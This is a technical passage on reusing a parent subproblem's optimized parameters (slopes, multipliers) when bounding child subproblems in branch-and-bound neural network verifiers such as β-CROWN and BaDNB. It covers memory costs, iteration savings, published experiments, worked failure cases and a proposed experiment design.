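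If a constraint's coefficients depend on intermediate bounds, recomputing those bounds produces a new version of the constraint. The old version remains valid, so the verifier can keep it with its old multiplier and add the new version with a multiplier of zero. This preserves the starting bound but adds a constraint each time. The verifier can instead replace the old version and reuse its multiplier, but this can lower the starting bound.

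### How much memory the stored values take

The Wide network in De Palma and colleagues' tests has 6,244 ReLUs, in layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100. In single precision, at 4 bytes per value, the storage for one subproblem is as follows.

| Stored values | Number | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 6,244 | 25 kB |
| Adam's two averages for ρ | 12,488 | 50 kB |
| A separate copy of the best ρ | 6,244 | 25 kB |
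| Intermediate bounds l and u | 12,488 | 50 kB |

BaDNB never updates its intermediate bounds, so it can keep one copy of them for the whole tree. It needs the copy of the best ρ only while the optimizer runs. If the verifier discards Adam's averages, the 25 kB for ρ is most of what it stores for each waiting subproblem. Even keeping all 11,259 subproblems in an average run on this network would take only about 280 MB.

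For α,β-CROWN, the final bound needs at most 6,244 slopes, which is again 25 kB, plus one β for each split. The number of slopes is much larger if the verifier also optimizes the intermediate bounds, because each intermediate bound then has its own slopes for all the unstable neurons in earlier layers. For L layers of d neurons each, Wang and colleagues give the total as O(L²d²) slopes. They reduce this to O(L²d) by sharing slopes among all the neurons of a layer.

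On the Wide network, with every neuron unstable, the count without sharing would be

2 × [2,048 × 4,096 + 100 × (4,096 + 2,048)] ≈ 18 million.

The factor of 2 is there because each neuron has a lower and an upper limit. This comes to about 72 MB for one subproblem and 14 GB for a batch of 200. With sharing, each layer needs only one set of slopes for its lower limits and one for its upper limits, so the count is

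2 × [4,096 + (4,096 + 2,048)] = 20,480,

or 82 kB. Sharing thus makes it practical to store these slopes for every subproblem, but it also means that one set of slopes has to suit all the neurons in a layer. Stable neurons have no slopes, so the actual numbers are lower and fall further as the search adds splits.

Storing an active set takes extra space because each constraint must be identified. A neuron in the Wide network's second layer has up to 256 inputs, so recording which subset a constraint uses takes 256 bits, or 32 bytes, compared with 4 bytes for its multiplier. Storing one constraint for each neuron in that layer would take about 74 kB, three times as much as ρ. If a constraint holds throughout the tree, the verifier can store its description once and keep only the multiplier for each subproblem.

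A simplex basis is compact by comparison. It records whether each variable and constraint is in the basis or at one of its limits, which takes 2 bits per entry. For the Wide network's linear program, that is about 9 kB. But the solver also uses a factorization of the basis matrix, which it has to recompute if it returns to a subproblem after working elsewhere in the tree.

Siblings can share one stored copy of their parent's parameters until the optimizer runs on them. The saving is largest early in the search, when there are too few subproblems to fill a batch. At that stage, Guan and colleagues split each waiting subproblem several times before bounding any of the resulting subproblems, an idea they take from α,β-CROWN. With room for 200 subproblems and only one waiting, their formula gives eight levels of splits and up to 256 descendants. In a verifier with inheritance, all the descendants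 could start from the same stored values. For ρ, the nesting argument still holds across all eight levels, but a β-CROWN subproblem would have eight new multipliers to set at once.

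## How many iterations inheritance saves

To measure what a warm start saves, choose a target bound for a child and run the optimizer twice, once from a cold start and once from the parent's parameters. Each run stops when it first reaches the target, and the saving is

(iterations from the cold start) − (iterations from the warm start).

The number of iterations that inheritance saves depends on the target bound, and it can be negative. The most useful target is zero, because the verifier prunes a child once its bound reaches zero. Many children never reach it because even their best relaxed bound is below zero. For those children, a higher bound helps only by giving the grandchildren better starting parameters.

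In practice, a verifier rarely stops optimizing when a bound reaches a target. De Palma et al. and Wang et al. run the same number of iterations on every subproblem in a batch, so a warm start doesn't shorten any run unless someone lowers that number. Instead, each child ends with a higher bound, so the verifier prunes more children and the search needs fewer subproblems. A warm start can therefore reduce either the iterations per subproblem or the number of subproblems, and a verifier can trade one saving for the other but can't get both in full.

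### Counting steps on the two-neuron example

In the example, a warm start uses the parent's best slope, α = 0.25, while a cold start uses CROWN's default, α = 1. The new split multiplier β starts at zero in both cases. For simplicity, we assume each step moves every parameter by 0.05 in the direction that raises the bound, while keeping the parameter within its permitted range.

After a split on the second neuron, the bounds are

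- −|2α − 1 − β| in the positive child,
- −|2α + β| in the negative child.

Both children can reach 0. The table gives the number of steps needed to reach three targets.

| Target | Positive child, warm | Positive child, cold | Negative child, warm | Negative child, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| −0.2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| −0.05 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 20 |

In the negative child, the warm start saves 15 steps at every target. In the positive child, the saving shrinks from 4 steps to 2 as the target rises. There, the cold run can lower α and raise β at the same time, which gains 0.15 per step. The warm run would need to lower β, which is already zero, so only α can change and the gain is 0.1 per step.

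If the budget is instead fixed at five steps, both children reach 0 with warm starts, which proves the property. With cold starts they stop at −0.25 and −1.5, and the verifier has to split the first neuron too. The four grandchildren have no unstable neurons left to split, so only optimizing their multipliers can improve the bounds. If they also start cold, the one with z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 is at 0 immediately, but the other three need 10, 20 and 40 steps, so five steps each would not finish any of them.

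Splitting on the first neuron, by contrast, removes the only slope that affects the bound, so warm and cold starts are the same, both with β = 0. From there, the optimizer needs 30 steps in the positive child and 10 in the negative child just to return to the parent's bound of −0.5. Converting the lost slope into a multiplier saves all of those steps.

These counts also depend on the step size. With the decaying steps of Wang and colleagues, which start at 0.1 for slopes, the negative child of the second neuron reaches 0 in 3 iterations when it starts from the parent's slope and in 12 when it starts from CROWN's. With auto_LiRPA's default step size of 0.5, the counts are 1 and 3. The same inheritance has saved 15, 9 or 2 iterations, so a published saving would mean little without the step-size schedule.

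### A better starting bound is not always a shorter route

In Lagrangian decomposition, theory ties the number of iterations to the distance between the starting ρ and the nearest optimal ρ. Call this distance D, and let S be the largest length a supergradient can have. With a suitably chosen fixed step size, the best bound found in T supergradient steps is within

D·S/√T

of the optimum. Halving the distance therefore cuts the guaranteed number of steps to a quarter. The starting bound does not appear in the formula.

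In the example, the parent's multipliers are ρ = (−0.5, 0.5). The natural cold start is a fresh CROWN pass in each child, which gives (−2, 1) in the positive child of the second neuron and (−2, 0) in the negative one. The last two columns show the number of plain supergradient steps of size 0.2 needed for the bound to reach −0.2 or better.

| Child | Start | Starting bound | Distance D | Steps to −0.2 |
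|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Parent's ρ | −0.5 | 0.71 | 4 |
| Positive | Fresh CROWN pass | −1 | 0.71 | 1 or 2 |
| Negative | Parent's ρ | −0.5 | 0.71 | 4 |
| Negative | Fresh CROWN pass | −2 | 2 | 8 or 9 |

(Where two counts appear, the result depends on how the solver breaks ties between corners.)

In the negative child, the parent's ρ is much closer to the optimum than the CROWN start is, and it saves four or five steps. In the positive child, the parent's ρ gives a higher starting bound but is no closer to the optimum, and the CROWN start reaches the target first. The first supergradient at the CROWN start points almost straight at the optimal set, while the first step from the parent's ρ lowers the bound. Comparing starting bounds therefore does not reliably show which start needs fewer iterations.

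### Steps add up along a path

Inheritance saves more over a whole search than the saving at a single child suggests, because the parent also started from inherited parameters. A subproblem at depth 10 has ten ancestors, counting the root. If the verifier runs 20 iterations per subproblem, the parameters it inherits are the result of 200 earlier iterations, and its own 20 bring the total to 220.

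Subproblems with a common ancestor also share those earlier iterations. A complete tree of depth 10 has 2,047 subproblems, which take 40,940 iterations at 20 each. To give every subproblem the same total without inheritance, the verifier would have to run 20 iterations at the root, 40 on each of its children, and so on up to 220 on each subproblem at depth 10. That adds up to 409,620 iterations, about ten times as many as with inheritance.

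That factor of ten is optimistic because it assumes that an iteration on an ancestor helps the child as much as an iteration on the child itself. In the example, the two children of the second neuron need their parameters to move in opposite directions, so some of the parent's progress doesn't help one of them. Also, the multiplier for a neuron split one level up has been optimized for only 20 iterations, however deep the subproblem is.

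Split multipliers, however, can accumulate across generations to values that a single run from zero cannot reach. Under the schedule of Wang and colleagues, such a run can never raise β above 2.5, no matter how long it lasts. If the schedule restarts at each subproblem, an inherited β gains about 0.83 per generation, so a multiplier that needs to be 3 reaches that value in the fourth generation.

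Slopes depend less on inheritance at those settings. A slope can cross its whole range, from 1 to 0, in 12 of the 20 budgeted iterations if its gradient keeps the same sign. This is a best case, because in a real network thousands of slopes change together and their gradients change sign. Still, it suggests that a verifier with this schedule would lose more by resetting old multipliers than by resetting slopes.

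### Iteration settings in published verifiers

The budgets in use differ by more than a factor of ten.

| Verifier or solver | Iterations per subproblem |
|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20 |
| Decomposition dual, proximal solver | 100 |
| Decomposition dual, supergradient solver | 160 |
| Older dual of Dvijotham and colleagues | 260 |

The last three rows are the settings from De Palma and colleagues that give each solver equal time, so one proximal iteration takes as long as 1.6 supergradient iterations or 2.6 iterations on the older dual. The number of iterations saved can therefore be compared only within a solver, and savings between solvers have to be compared in time.

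Wang and colleagues say the main drawback of Lagrangian decomposition is that it typically needs hundreds of iterations to come close to the linear program's value. Inheritance can spread those iterations across a subproblem and its ancestors. At 160 iterations per subproblem, a subproblem two levels below the root starts with parameters that have already been optimized for 320 iterations.

It is harder to tell how much β-CROWN's budget of 20 iterations depends on inheritance. The published algorithm stores a lower bound, an upper bound and the region for each unproved subproblem, but not the values of α and β. The description of the experiments gives step sizes and batch sizes but no rule for initializing a child.

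These settings date from 2021 and may no longer match the defaults of α,β-CROWN. Those defaults matter because many users will never change them. For instance, the first example in the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues loads the default configuration and sets only the time limit.

Batching also limits how much time a shorter run can save. For the Base, Wide and Deep networks, Wang and colleagues bound subproblems in batches of 1,024, and Li and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands at once. If the bounds of 1,000 subproblems in a batch cross zero after five iterations and the other 24 need all twenty, the graphics processor still has to run twenty iterations. Removing the finished subproblems makes the later iterations smaller, but a small batch leaves much of the processor idle. For a warm start to save time, the verifier has to reduce the iterations that the slowest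 subproblems need or replace the finished ones with new subproblems.

### BaDNB's comparison of bounding methods

The experiment behind those three iteration counts is the closest published test of inheritance. De Palma and colleagues replaced only the method that the Gurobi-based verifier BaBSR uses to compute each subproblem's final bound. The three dual solvers started every child from its parent's multipliers and used CROWN at the root. A fourth method ran no iterations and kept the better of the CROWN and Wong–Kolter bounds. The table extends the earlier results for Base to the other solvers and networks. It shows the average time per property and the share of properties that reached the one-hour limit.

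| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older dual, 260 iterations | 813 s, 20% | 639 s, 13% | 257 s, 4% |
| Supergradient, 160 iterations | 776 s, 19% | 562 s, 12% | 229 s, 3% |
| Proximal, 100 iterations | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |
| Propagation, no iterations | 2,418 s, 66% | 3,043 s, 84% | 2,055 s, 53% |

The average numbers of subproblems were as follows.

| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
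|---|---|---|---|
| Older dual | 135,686 | 73,592 | 21,929 |
| Supergradient | 147,347 | 74,274 | 14,851 |
| Proximal | 166,478 | 80,704 | 18,140 |
| Propagation | 725,628 | 736,415 | 382,353 |

The one-hour time limit makes the gap look smaller than it is. On Wide, propagation timed out on 84% of properties, and those runs account for 3,024 seconds of propagation's average time, which is almost all of it. The timeouts also cut off its subproblem counts.

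De Palma and colleagues had also compared these methods on single bounds, without branching, and found a smaller advantage for the dual solvers. They attribute the difference to inheritance, since a dual solver can reuse the parent's dual information when bounding a child, while a propagation method has none to pass on.

This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. All three dual solvers inherit the parent's parameters, and the only method that doesn't inherit also doesn't optimize, so the gap could come from optimization alone. Branching would enlarge the gap even without inheritance, because a slightly looser bound leaves more children unpruned at every level and the extra subproblems multiply with depth. The experiment lacks a dual solver that runs the same number of iterations but starts every child from CROWN.

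The single-bound test gives some idea of how a solver would behave if it started from CROWN instead of the parent's parameters, since every dual solver in that test started from CROWN. A few iterations removed the loosest of CROWN's bounds, and larger budgets kept improving the average. A cold start would therefore make up part of its disadvantage quickly. Inheritance would save few iterations on a child that needs only a rough bound, and more on one that is hard to prune.

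The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much time fewer iterations would save. Dividing the average time by the average number of subproblems gives the following.

| Network | Supergradient, ms per subproblem | Propagation, ms per subproblem | Difference as a share of supergradient time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.3 | 3.3 | 37% |
| Wide | 7.6 | 4.1 | 45% |
| Deep | 15.4 | 5.4 | 65% |

Propagation spends most of its time on work that every method in this experiment had to do, such as updating intermediate bounds after each split. If the extra time over propagation is the time spent on iterations, halving the number of iterations would shorten the time per subproblem by about 18% on Base, 23% on Wide and 33% on Deep. The estimate is probably too high for Deep, because many of its search trees are small and partly full batches raise the time per subproblem for reasons unrelated to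 iterations. A verifier that keeps the root's intermediate bounds, as BaDNB does, avoids much of this shared work, so iterations should take up a larger share of its time.

### Deciding when to run more iterations

BaDNB moves through a list of increasing iteration counts. It determines when to move to the next count by comparing the average gain from parent to child, i(p), with the gain from a larger count on a test subproblem.

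Let L_j be the test subproblem's bound with the current count and t_j the time it takes, and let L_(j+1) and t_(j+1) be the same quantities for the next count. The verifier switches when

i(p) < (L_(j+1) − L_j) · t_j / t_(j+1),

where p is the subproblem with the lowest bound in the batch. Suppose doubling the iterations doubles the time and raises the test bound from −0.60 to −0.50. The right-hand side is 0.10 × 1/2 = 0.05, so the verifier doubles its iterations once the average gain per split falls below 0.05.

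Inheritance distorts the left-hand side because a child that starts from its parent's multipliers continues its parent's optimization, and i(p) counts the resulting improvement as a gain from splitting. In the two-neuron example, suppose the parent's optimizer stopped early at ρ = (−1, 0.5), where the bound is −1. The verifier then splits the first neuron, which cannot improve the best bound. Each child starts at −1 and, with enough iterations, reaches −0.5. The rule counts this 0.5 as a gain from splitting, although the parent could have made the same gain without splitting.

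With warm starts, the measurement error favours splitting, and it is largest when the optimizer is furthest from finished, which is when more iterations would help most. The children do end up with better bounds, but the verifier has run two optimizations to get what one would have given it. Cold starts would bias the measurement against splitting.

The right-hand side may also be too small. If the test subproblem starts from its parent's multipliers, it starts near the optimum, and a larger iteration count adds little. The measured gain also jumps briefly after each switch to a larger count, unless the verifier bounds the parent again. The formula compares parent and child at the same count, but a parent bounded before the switch had fewer iterations, so the next few gains include the effect of the larger budget.

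A control would remove most of this distortion. For a small sample of parents, the verifier could also run the next batch of iterations on the unsplit parent and subtract the parent's improvement from the child's gain. In the example, this gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the correct value for that split.

Despite these biases, the rule helped on Base and Deep as well as Wide. The following runs otherwise use the same branching rule, proximal solver and root-only intermediate bounds.

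| Network | Time, fixed count (s) | Time, adaptive count (s) | Subproblems, fixed | Subproblems, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 329.5 | 309.3 | 97,219 | 38,497 |
| Wide | 230.3 | 165.5 | 43,953 | 11,259 |
| Deep | 11.4 | 10.5 | 534 | 368 |

De Palma and colleagues describe the result on Wide as a 40% reduction in time, but the figures show a 28% reduction, equivalent to a 39% increase in speed. On Base, the search needed 60% fewer subproblems but only 6% less time, because each subproblem took longer. Every run used warm starts, so the experiment shows that children could still benefit from more iterations after inheriting their parents' parameters, but not how many more they would have needed from a cold start.

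### Ablations that come close

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when β-CROWN optimizes only some of its parameters. When they left the intermediate bounds out of the optimization, adjusting both α and β took 140 seconds per property on Base and 133,346 branches. Adjusting only one of the two took 174 seconds and 163,037 branches in one case, and 234 seconds and 233,234 branches in the other. With the same 20 iterations, the better bounds from adjusting both shrank the search tree by up to 43%.

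When the verifier also optimized the intermediate bounds, adjusting both α and β was again fastest, at 118 seconds, but this time it used 208,018 branches, more than either partial version. It also timed out on fewer properties, 3% instead of 4%. A faster verifier can visit more subproblems before the time limit and can finish difficult properties that need large trees, and both raise the average branch count. A test of warm starts that reported only subproblem counts could mislead in the same way. Neither version of this ablation changed how a child's parameters were initialized.

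A limited search through September 2026 found no published experiment that ran the same verifier with both parent starts and cold starts. In related work, *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reuses information between different properties, which most verifiers treat separately. It does this inside SYMPHONY, a mixed-integer programming solver, and is by its own account the first study to do so at the solver level. According to the paper, nobody has compared SYMPHONY with the best mixed-integer solvers on verification problems, so the baseline is not state of the art.

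Results on reusing parameters between properties would not carry over to parent and child. A new property can change the objective or the set of inputs, and its minimum may be higher or lower than the old one. A split changes much less, so a child should usually gain more from its parent's parameters than one property gains from another's.

### An experiment that would isolate the saving

Complete runs are hard to compare because the starting point affects the whole search. Different bounds lead to different pruning, and branching rules that use dual values, such as UPB, may then choose different splits. After a few levels, runs with different starting points are solving different subproblems.

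A first stage could avoid this by replaying subproblems from a recorded search. The Base, Wide and Deep benchmark would suit it, since both groups have published results on its 300 properties. For a sample of children at various depths, the recording would hold the splits, the intermediate bounds and the parent's final parameters. The optimizer would then run on each child from several starts:

- the parent's parameters, with any new β at zero;
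- the same, with the lost slope converted into β;
- a fresh CROWN pass, with every β at zero;
- the parent's parameters on the unsplit parent, as the control for continued optimization.

For Lagrangian decomposition, the second start is unnecessary because a split adds no multiplier.

Each start should have its own tuned step size. De Palma and colleagues used smaller steps inside the search tree to suit inherited multipliers, and using those steps for a cold start would put it at an unfair disadvantage. Each run should last several hundred iterations and record the best bound so far after each one. These records give the number of iterations needed to reach the parent's bound, to reach zero, and to come within, say, 5% of the distance between the parent's bound and the linear program's value. Some runs will never reach a target, and dropping them would hide the worst cases, so the results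 should give the share of runs that reached each target within each iteration budget, alongside the median count.

Comparing warm and cold starts at each depth would test whether the benefit accumulates along a path. If it does, the gap between them should widen with depth. An additional cold run with the path's full budget (220 iterations at depth 10 in the earlier calculation) would show how much of the ancestors' work was still useful. If the cold run took 60 iterations to match the warm result after 20, the 200 inherited iterations were worth about 40 cold ones.

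The second stage would run complete searches under a time limit to test whether using fewer iterations also reduces the total running time. The warm and cold versions should each use their own best iteration count, chosen from a range such as 5 to 300 using properties outside the test set. If both versions used 20 iterations, the comparison would favour the warm start, while 300 would hide its advantage. The comparison can include times and timeouts for all the test properties, but it should include subproblem counts only for those that both versions finish.

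## When inherited parameters slow or weaken the bound

A warm start can work worse for a child than a cold start. The bound stays valid, but poor inherited values can waste iterations and sometimes keep the optimization from reaching a better bound.

Published work explains when a slope enters the bound, how CROWN's bound can worsen on a smaller box, and why one form of optimization is non-concave. This section uses the verifiers' equations to derive the consequences for a child that inherits its parent's parameters. Small examples can show that these failures are possible, but not how often they occur in real networks.

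### Slopes that the parent never trained

Under the relaxation rule of Wang and colleagues, a slope gets no gradient while the coefficient on its neuron's output is negative. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the reverse rule for upper bounds, where a slope matters only when the coefficient is negative. Luna optimizes α once for each bound.

A split in a later layer can change the coefficient's sign. Let y = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], let w = y − 0.5 be the input to a second-layer neuron with limits −0.5 and 0.5, and let

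f(x) = 0.2y − ReLU(w) + 0.15x.

The upper edge for the neuron on w is y/2, so the parent's coefficient on y is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The pass therefore uses the upper edge for y, so α stays at CROWN's default of 1 however long the optimizer runs. After a negative split on w, that neuron outputs zero and the coefficient on y becomes 0.2, so the child's bound now depends on α.

| Subproblem | Coefficient on y | Expression | Bound |
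|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, any α | −0.3 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Child, inherited α = 1 | 0.2 | 0.35x | −0.35 |
| Child, α = 0 | 0.2 | 0.15x | −0.15 |

The child's bound starts 0.2 below its parent's. With the step sizes of Wang and colleagues, the optimizer needs 12 of its 20 iterations to reduce α to 0, which only restores the parent's bound. Rescaling the slope to preserve the parent's coefficient on x would require α = −0.75, which is outside the allowed range.

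Comparing the warm start with a cold start would not reveal this failure, since both use α = 1. Borrowing the slope from an upper-bound pass would not help either, because for the same parent that pass reaches the best upper bound on f, 0.175, with a slope of 1 on y.

To detect untrained slopes, the verifier can store one bit per neuron, recording whether its coefficient was ever non-negative while the optimizer ran. This takes less than a kilobyte for the Wide network's 6,244 neurons. It is more reliable than checking whether a slope still has its initial value, because clipping can hold a trained slope at 1. In the child's first backward pass, the verifier can then find which untrained slopes now have a non-negative coefficient. It can evaluate the bound with all of those slopes at 0 and with all of them at 1, and keep the better setting.

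A slope can also be out of date if it was optimized near the root and then stopped changing for several generations while its coefficient was negative. Recording the depth of each slope's last update would identify these slopes too.

Lagrangian decomposition does not have this problem, because a neuron's ρ has a nonzero supergradient whenever the two copies of its input differ, regardless of the sign of the coefficient on the output.

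### Optima that move when the limits change

Recomputing intermediate bounds can lower a child's bound even when they all become tighter. One cause is the switch in CROWN's slope rule described earlier. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives an example with a single ReLU, whose lower bound falls from 0 to −1 when the input interval shrinks from [−3, 2] to [−1, 2].

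The paper also shows that such losses are limited. It defines a looser interval method that gives an unstable ReLU the output range [l, u] instead of [0, u]. This method's bounds never loosen when the box shrinks, and CROWN's bounds always lie inside them. CROWN's bounds therefore still converge to the exact value as the box shrinks to a point.

The single-ReLU example supports inheritance, because a child that inherited the parent's slope of 0 would keep the bound at 0.

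With fixed slopes, tighter limits cannot weaken the bound for a network with one hidden layer as long as its neurons stay unstable, because the new upper edge lies on or below the old one over the parent's whole range. The best parameters can still change. In the two-neuron example, raising the lower limit on z2 from −1 to −0.5 leaves the bound at −0.5 for the inherited α = 0.25, but the best bound rises to −1/3, at α = 1/3. In Lagrangian decomposition, the inherited ρ = (−0.5, 0.5) also gives a starting bound of −0.5, and the optimal ρ becomes (−2/3, 2/3).

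With a second hidden layer, a child that inherits α can get a worse bound than its parent. In the earlier two-layer network, f(x) = y − ReLU(w) − 0.25x, with y and w as above, the parent's bound is 0 at α = 0.5. Cutting the input box to [−1, 0.75] lowers the upper limit on w from 0.5 to 0.25. The upper edge for that neuron then changes from y/2 to y/3, which raises the coefficient on y from 1/2 to 2/3. With α still at 0.5, the expression becomes x/12 and the bound falls to about −0.083, although the box is smaller and no limit is looser.

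*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) argues the opposite. It uses induction over the layers to argue that fixing one unstable ReLU tightens the linear bounds on later neurons, so the child's bounding function is at least as high as the parent's at every input of the child. This does not hold in general if the slopes stay fixed. For example, with α = 0.5, the negative split on w in the two-layer network lowered the bound from 0 to −0.25 at an input that the child still contains.

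The induction works for this split if the verifier bounds each use of y separately. It would then replace the direct use of y with αx and the use inside w with (x + 1)/2. The parent's expression would be −0.25 at α = 0.5, and the split would add (x + 1)/4, which is never negative. The standard backward pass instead combines the two uses of y before it chooses a line. This gives the parent a better bound, 0 instead of −0.25, but the child can lose that improvement when the split changes how the two uses combine.

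To test for a loss, the verifier can evaluate the child twice with the same parameters, once with the parent's limits and once with the new ones. If the new limits give a weaker bound, rescaling the inherited slopes may recover the loss. In the example with the smaller box, α = 0.5 × (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.375 brings the bound back to 0. Keeping the parent's upper edge for the affected neuron would also work, because that line remains valid in the child. The verifier could still use the new limits to find neurons that have become stable.

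De Palma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both largely avoid this problem by keeping other neurons' limits fixed after a split. Their results therefore do not show how often recomputing those limits would have made the inherited parameters a worse starting point.

### Local optima in joint optimization

In the cases so far, enough iterations would make up for poor inherited parameters. This may not be true when the verifier optimizes the intermediate bounds together with the final bound. Wang and colleagues note that this joint problem is non-convex (non-concave when written as a maximization), but that the bounds remain sound. They do not examine whether inherited values can trap the search, but an example shows that this can happen.

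Sharing slopes among the neurons of a layer, as Wang and colleagues do to save memory, is enough to create a trap. Let y = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], and consider two second-layer neurons with inputs

w1 = y and w2 = y − x.

Neither input is ever negative, so ideal bounds would make both neurons stable. With a shared slope a for y, the lower bounds are −a for w1 and −(1 − a) for w2, and both upper bounds are 1. Setting a = 0 makes the first neuron stable and a = 1 makes the second stable, but no value does both.

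Suppose that, when the backward pass reaches this layer, the expression to bound is

|x| − c1·ReLU(w1) − c2·ReLU(w2),

where c1 and c2 are positive and |x| comes from other neurons. For the weights below, the term |x| keeps the relaxed minimum at x = 0. With the other slopes at their best values, the bound is then

−c1·(0.5 + a)/(1 + a) − c2·(1.5 − a)/(2 − a).

The parent has c1 = 2 and c2 = 1. Suppose a split in a later layer swaps the two weights.

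| Shared slope a | Parent's bound | Child's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.75 | −2.00 |
| 0.25 | −1.91 | −2.03 |
| 0.5 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 1 | −2.00 | −1.75 |

The parent's best value for the slope a is 0, and the child's is 1. But the child's bound gets worse as a moves away from 0, so a gradient method that starts there stays there, and more iterations would never improve the bound past −2. Resetting a to 1, CROWN's default, and then refitting the other slopes would give −1.75.

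To test whether inherited parameters trap the optimization at a weaker bound, the verifier has to run it from a second starting point for long enough to compare the final bounds. Doing this for every subproblem would double the work, but the verifier could test a small random sample and reset the shared slopes more often if the second starting point often gives a tighter bound.

A better remedy is to intersect the parent's and child's limits, as before. In the example, the parent's slope of 0 proves that w1 is never negative, which also holds in the child. Restarting the child from a = 1 proves that w2 is never negative either. With both limits, the bound is −1.5, better than any single value of a gives. A cold start for the slopes therefore works well with inherited limits.

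If every intermediate bound had its own slopes and multipliers, the verifier could also avoid the trap by optimizing one layer at a time. Tighter limits in earlier layers never lower the best value of a later limit, so the verifier can finish each layer before starting the next. With the earlier limits fixed, optimizing each limit is a linear program, which the decomposition dual can solve without local optima. The difficulty is the number of parameters, about 18 million for the Wide network by the earlier count.

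For the final bound, Lagrangian decomposition with fixed limits has no suboptimal local maxima because its dual is concave. A bad inherited ρ can take many iterations to correct, but a suitable step-size schedule still leads to the best bound. β-CROWN's optimization also becomes easier near the bottom of the search tree. Wang and colleagues show that once every unstable neuron has been split, no slopes remain to be optimized and the problem is concave in β.

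### Multipliers from nearly infeasible subproblems

In an infeasible subproblem, the multipliers can grow without limit. When the splits leave only a narrow region, the best multipliers can be finite but very large. A child may need much smaller multipliers than its parent.

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and suppose earlier splits require

x1 ≥ 0 and 0.1x2 − x1 ≥ 0.

The remaining inputs form a wedge that covers just over 1% of the box. Let f = −2·ReLU(−x2), which omits the outputs of the two split neurons to keep the example short. The upper edge of the remaining ReLU gives f ≥ x2 − 1. The two split constraints together imply x2 ≥ 0, but because the second contains only 0.1x2, their multipliers must both be 10 to cancel the x2 term. The parent's best bound is then −1, compared with −2 when both multipliers are zero.

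The next split is on the third neuron, whose input is −x2. The table gives each child's bound when the two older multipliers both equal β and the new one is zero.

| Child | Bound | At β = 10 | At β = 0 | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 ≥ 0 | −0.1β | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 ≤ 0 | −\|2 − 0.1β\| | −1 | −2 | 20 |

In the child with x2 ≥ 0, a cold start is already optimal, while the warm start has to lower both multipliers from 10. The schedule of Wang and colleagues would move each multiplier by about 0.83 in 20 iterations, raising the bound only from −1 to −0.92, and a longer run could not move either multiplier by more than 2.5. In the sibling, the large multipliers are useful, and even larger ones would be better.

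A fixed cap on β would help one child and hurt the other. A better test is to multiply all the inherited multipliers by a common factor t and check whether the bound rises or falls. The derivative at t = 1 is

Σ β_j · (∂bound/∂β_j),

which the verifier can compute from gradients it already has. It is −1 in the child with x2 ≥ 0 and 1 in its sibling. A line search over t then finds the best value in each case, t = 0 and t = 2, and both children reach a bound of 0.

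The line search also helps with subproblems that are infeasible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizer can miss infeasibility when it has not converged, although this affects only speed, not soundness. In the example, replacing the second constraint with 0.1x2 − x1 − 0.2 ≥ 0 leaves no feasible inputs. Before the third split, the multipliers would have to reach about 6.7 to raise the bound to zero. Even if both grew by the full step size at every iteration, they would need nine generations of 20 iterations to get there. Resetting them in each child would lose that progress, while a line search could find the necessary size in a few evaluations.

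Wang and colleagues propose a line search to guarantee convergence and detect infeasibility in subproblems where every unstable neuron has been split. Searching over t earlier in the tree would apply the same idea with less computation, but it would adjust only the overall size of the multipliers, not their ratios.

### Siblings whose optima lie in opposite directions

The children with x2 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ 0 both inherited multipliers of 10, but their best values were 0 and 20. Lagrangian decomposition explains why useful splits tend to produce this mismatch.

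Suppose the parent's ρ is optimal and its relaxed solution places the split neuron partway along the triangle's upper edge, at input z*. As shown earlier, (l, 0) and (u, u) then both minimize the neuron's cost, and each child keeps only one of them: (u, u) in the positive child and (l, 0) in the negative child. If the previous piece of the network still places the input at z*, the first supergradient for that neuron's multiplier is

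- u − z*, which is positive, in the positive child,
- l − z*, which is negative, in the negative child.

The optimizer therefore raises the multiplier in one child and lowers it in the other, as the second neuron's split required in the two-neuron example. (Ties between corners can delay the movement by a step.)

No shared starting point can be close to both children's optima, since moving the inherited ρ towards one would move it away from the other. A fresh CROWN pass has an advantage because it accounts for the split and gives each child a different starting point.

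The verifier can detect opposed siblings by subtracting the parent's ρ from each child's final ρ and taking the dot product of the two differences. A negative result means ρ moved in opposing directions in the two children. In the example, the shortest moves to the two optima are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which are exact opposites.

By then both children have been optimized, but the verifier can use the result if it splits the same neuron elsewhere in the tree. For each new child, it could add the difference recorded for the same side of the split to the new parent's ρ. The shifted values still give a valid bound, but it may be lower than the parent's, so the verifier should compare them with the unshifted ρ. Storing both differences for every neuron of the Wide network would take about 312 MB, or less if the verifier stored them only for neurons it had split.

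### Choosing between two starts

The simplest general remedy is to evaluate both the inherited parameters and a cold start, then optimize from the better one. The extra evaluation adds roughly 5% to β-CROWN's 20 iterations and less than 1% to the 160 iterations of the decomposition's supergradient solver.

Choosing the start with the higher bound works for the two children with large multipliers, where it picks the cold start for x2 ≥ 0 and the warm start for x2 ≤ 0. But in the positive child of the two-neuron example, it would reject the CROWN pass, which is the faster start, because its bound is lower.

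Running a few steps from each starting point is a better test. The best bounds after two steps of size 0.2 are as follows.

| Child | Parent's ρ | Fresh CROWN pass |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.5 | −0.2 or better |
| Negative | −0.5 | −1.4 or worse |

A two-step trial therefore identifies the faster start in both children. The two steps on the rejected start add about 10% to a budget of 20 iterations and just over 1% to a budget of 160. The best trial length would depend on the network, and a short trial can still lead to the worse start if the better one improves slowly at first. A short trial also cannot reliably escape a local optimum.

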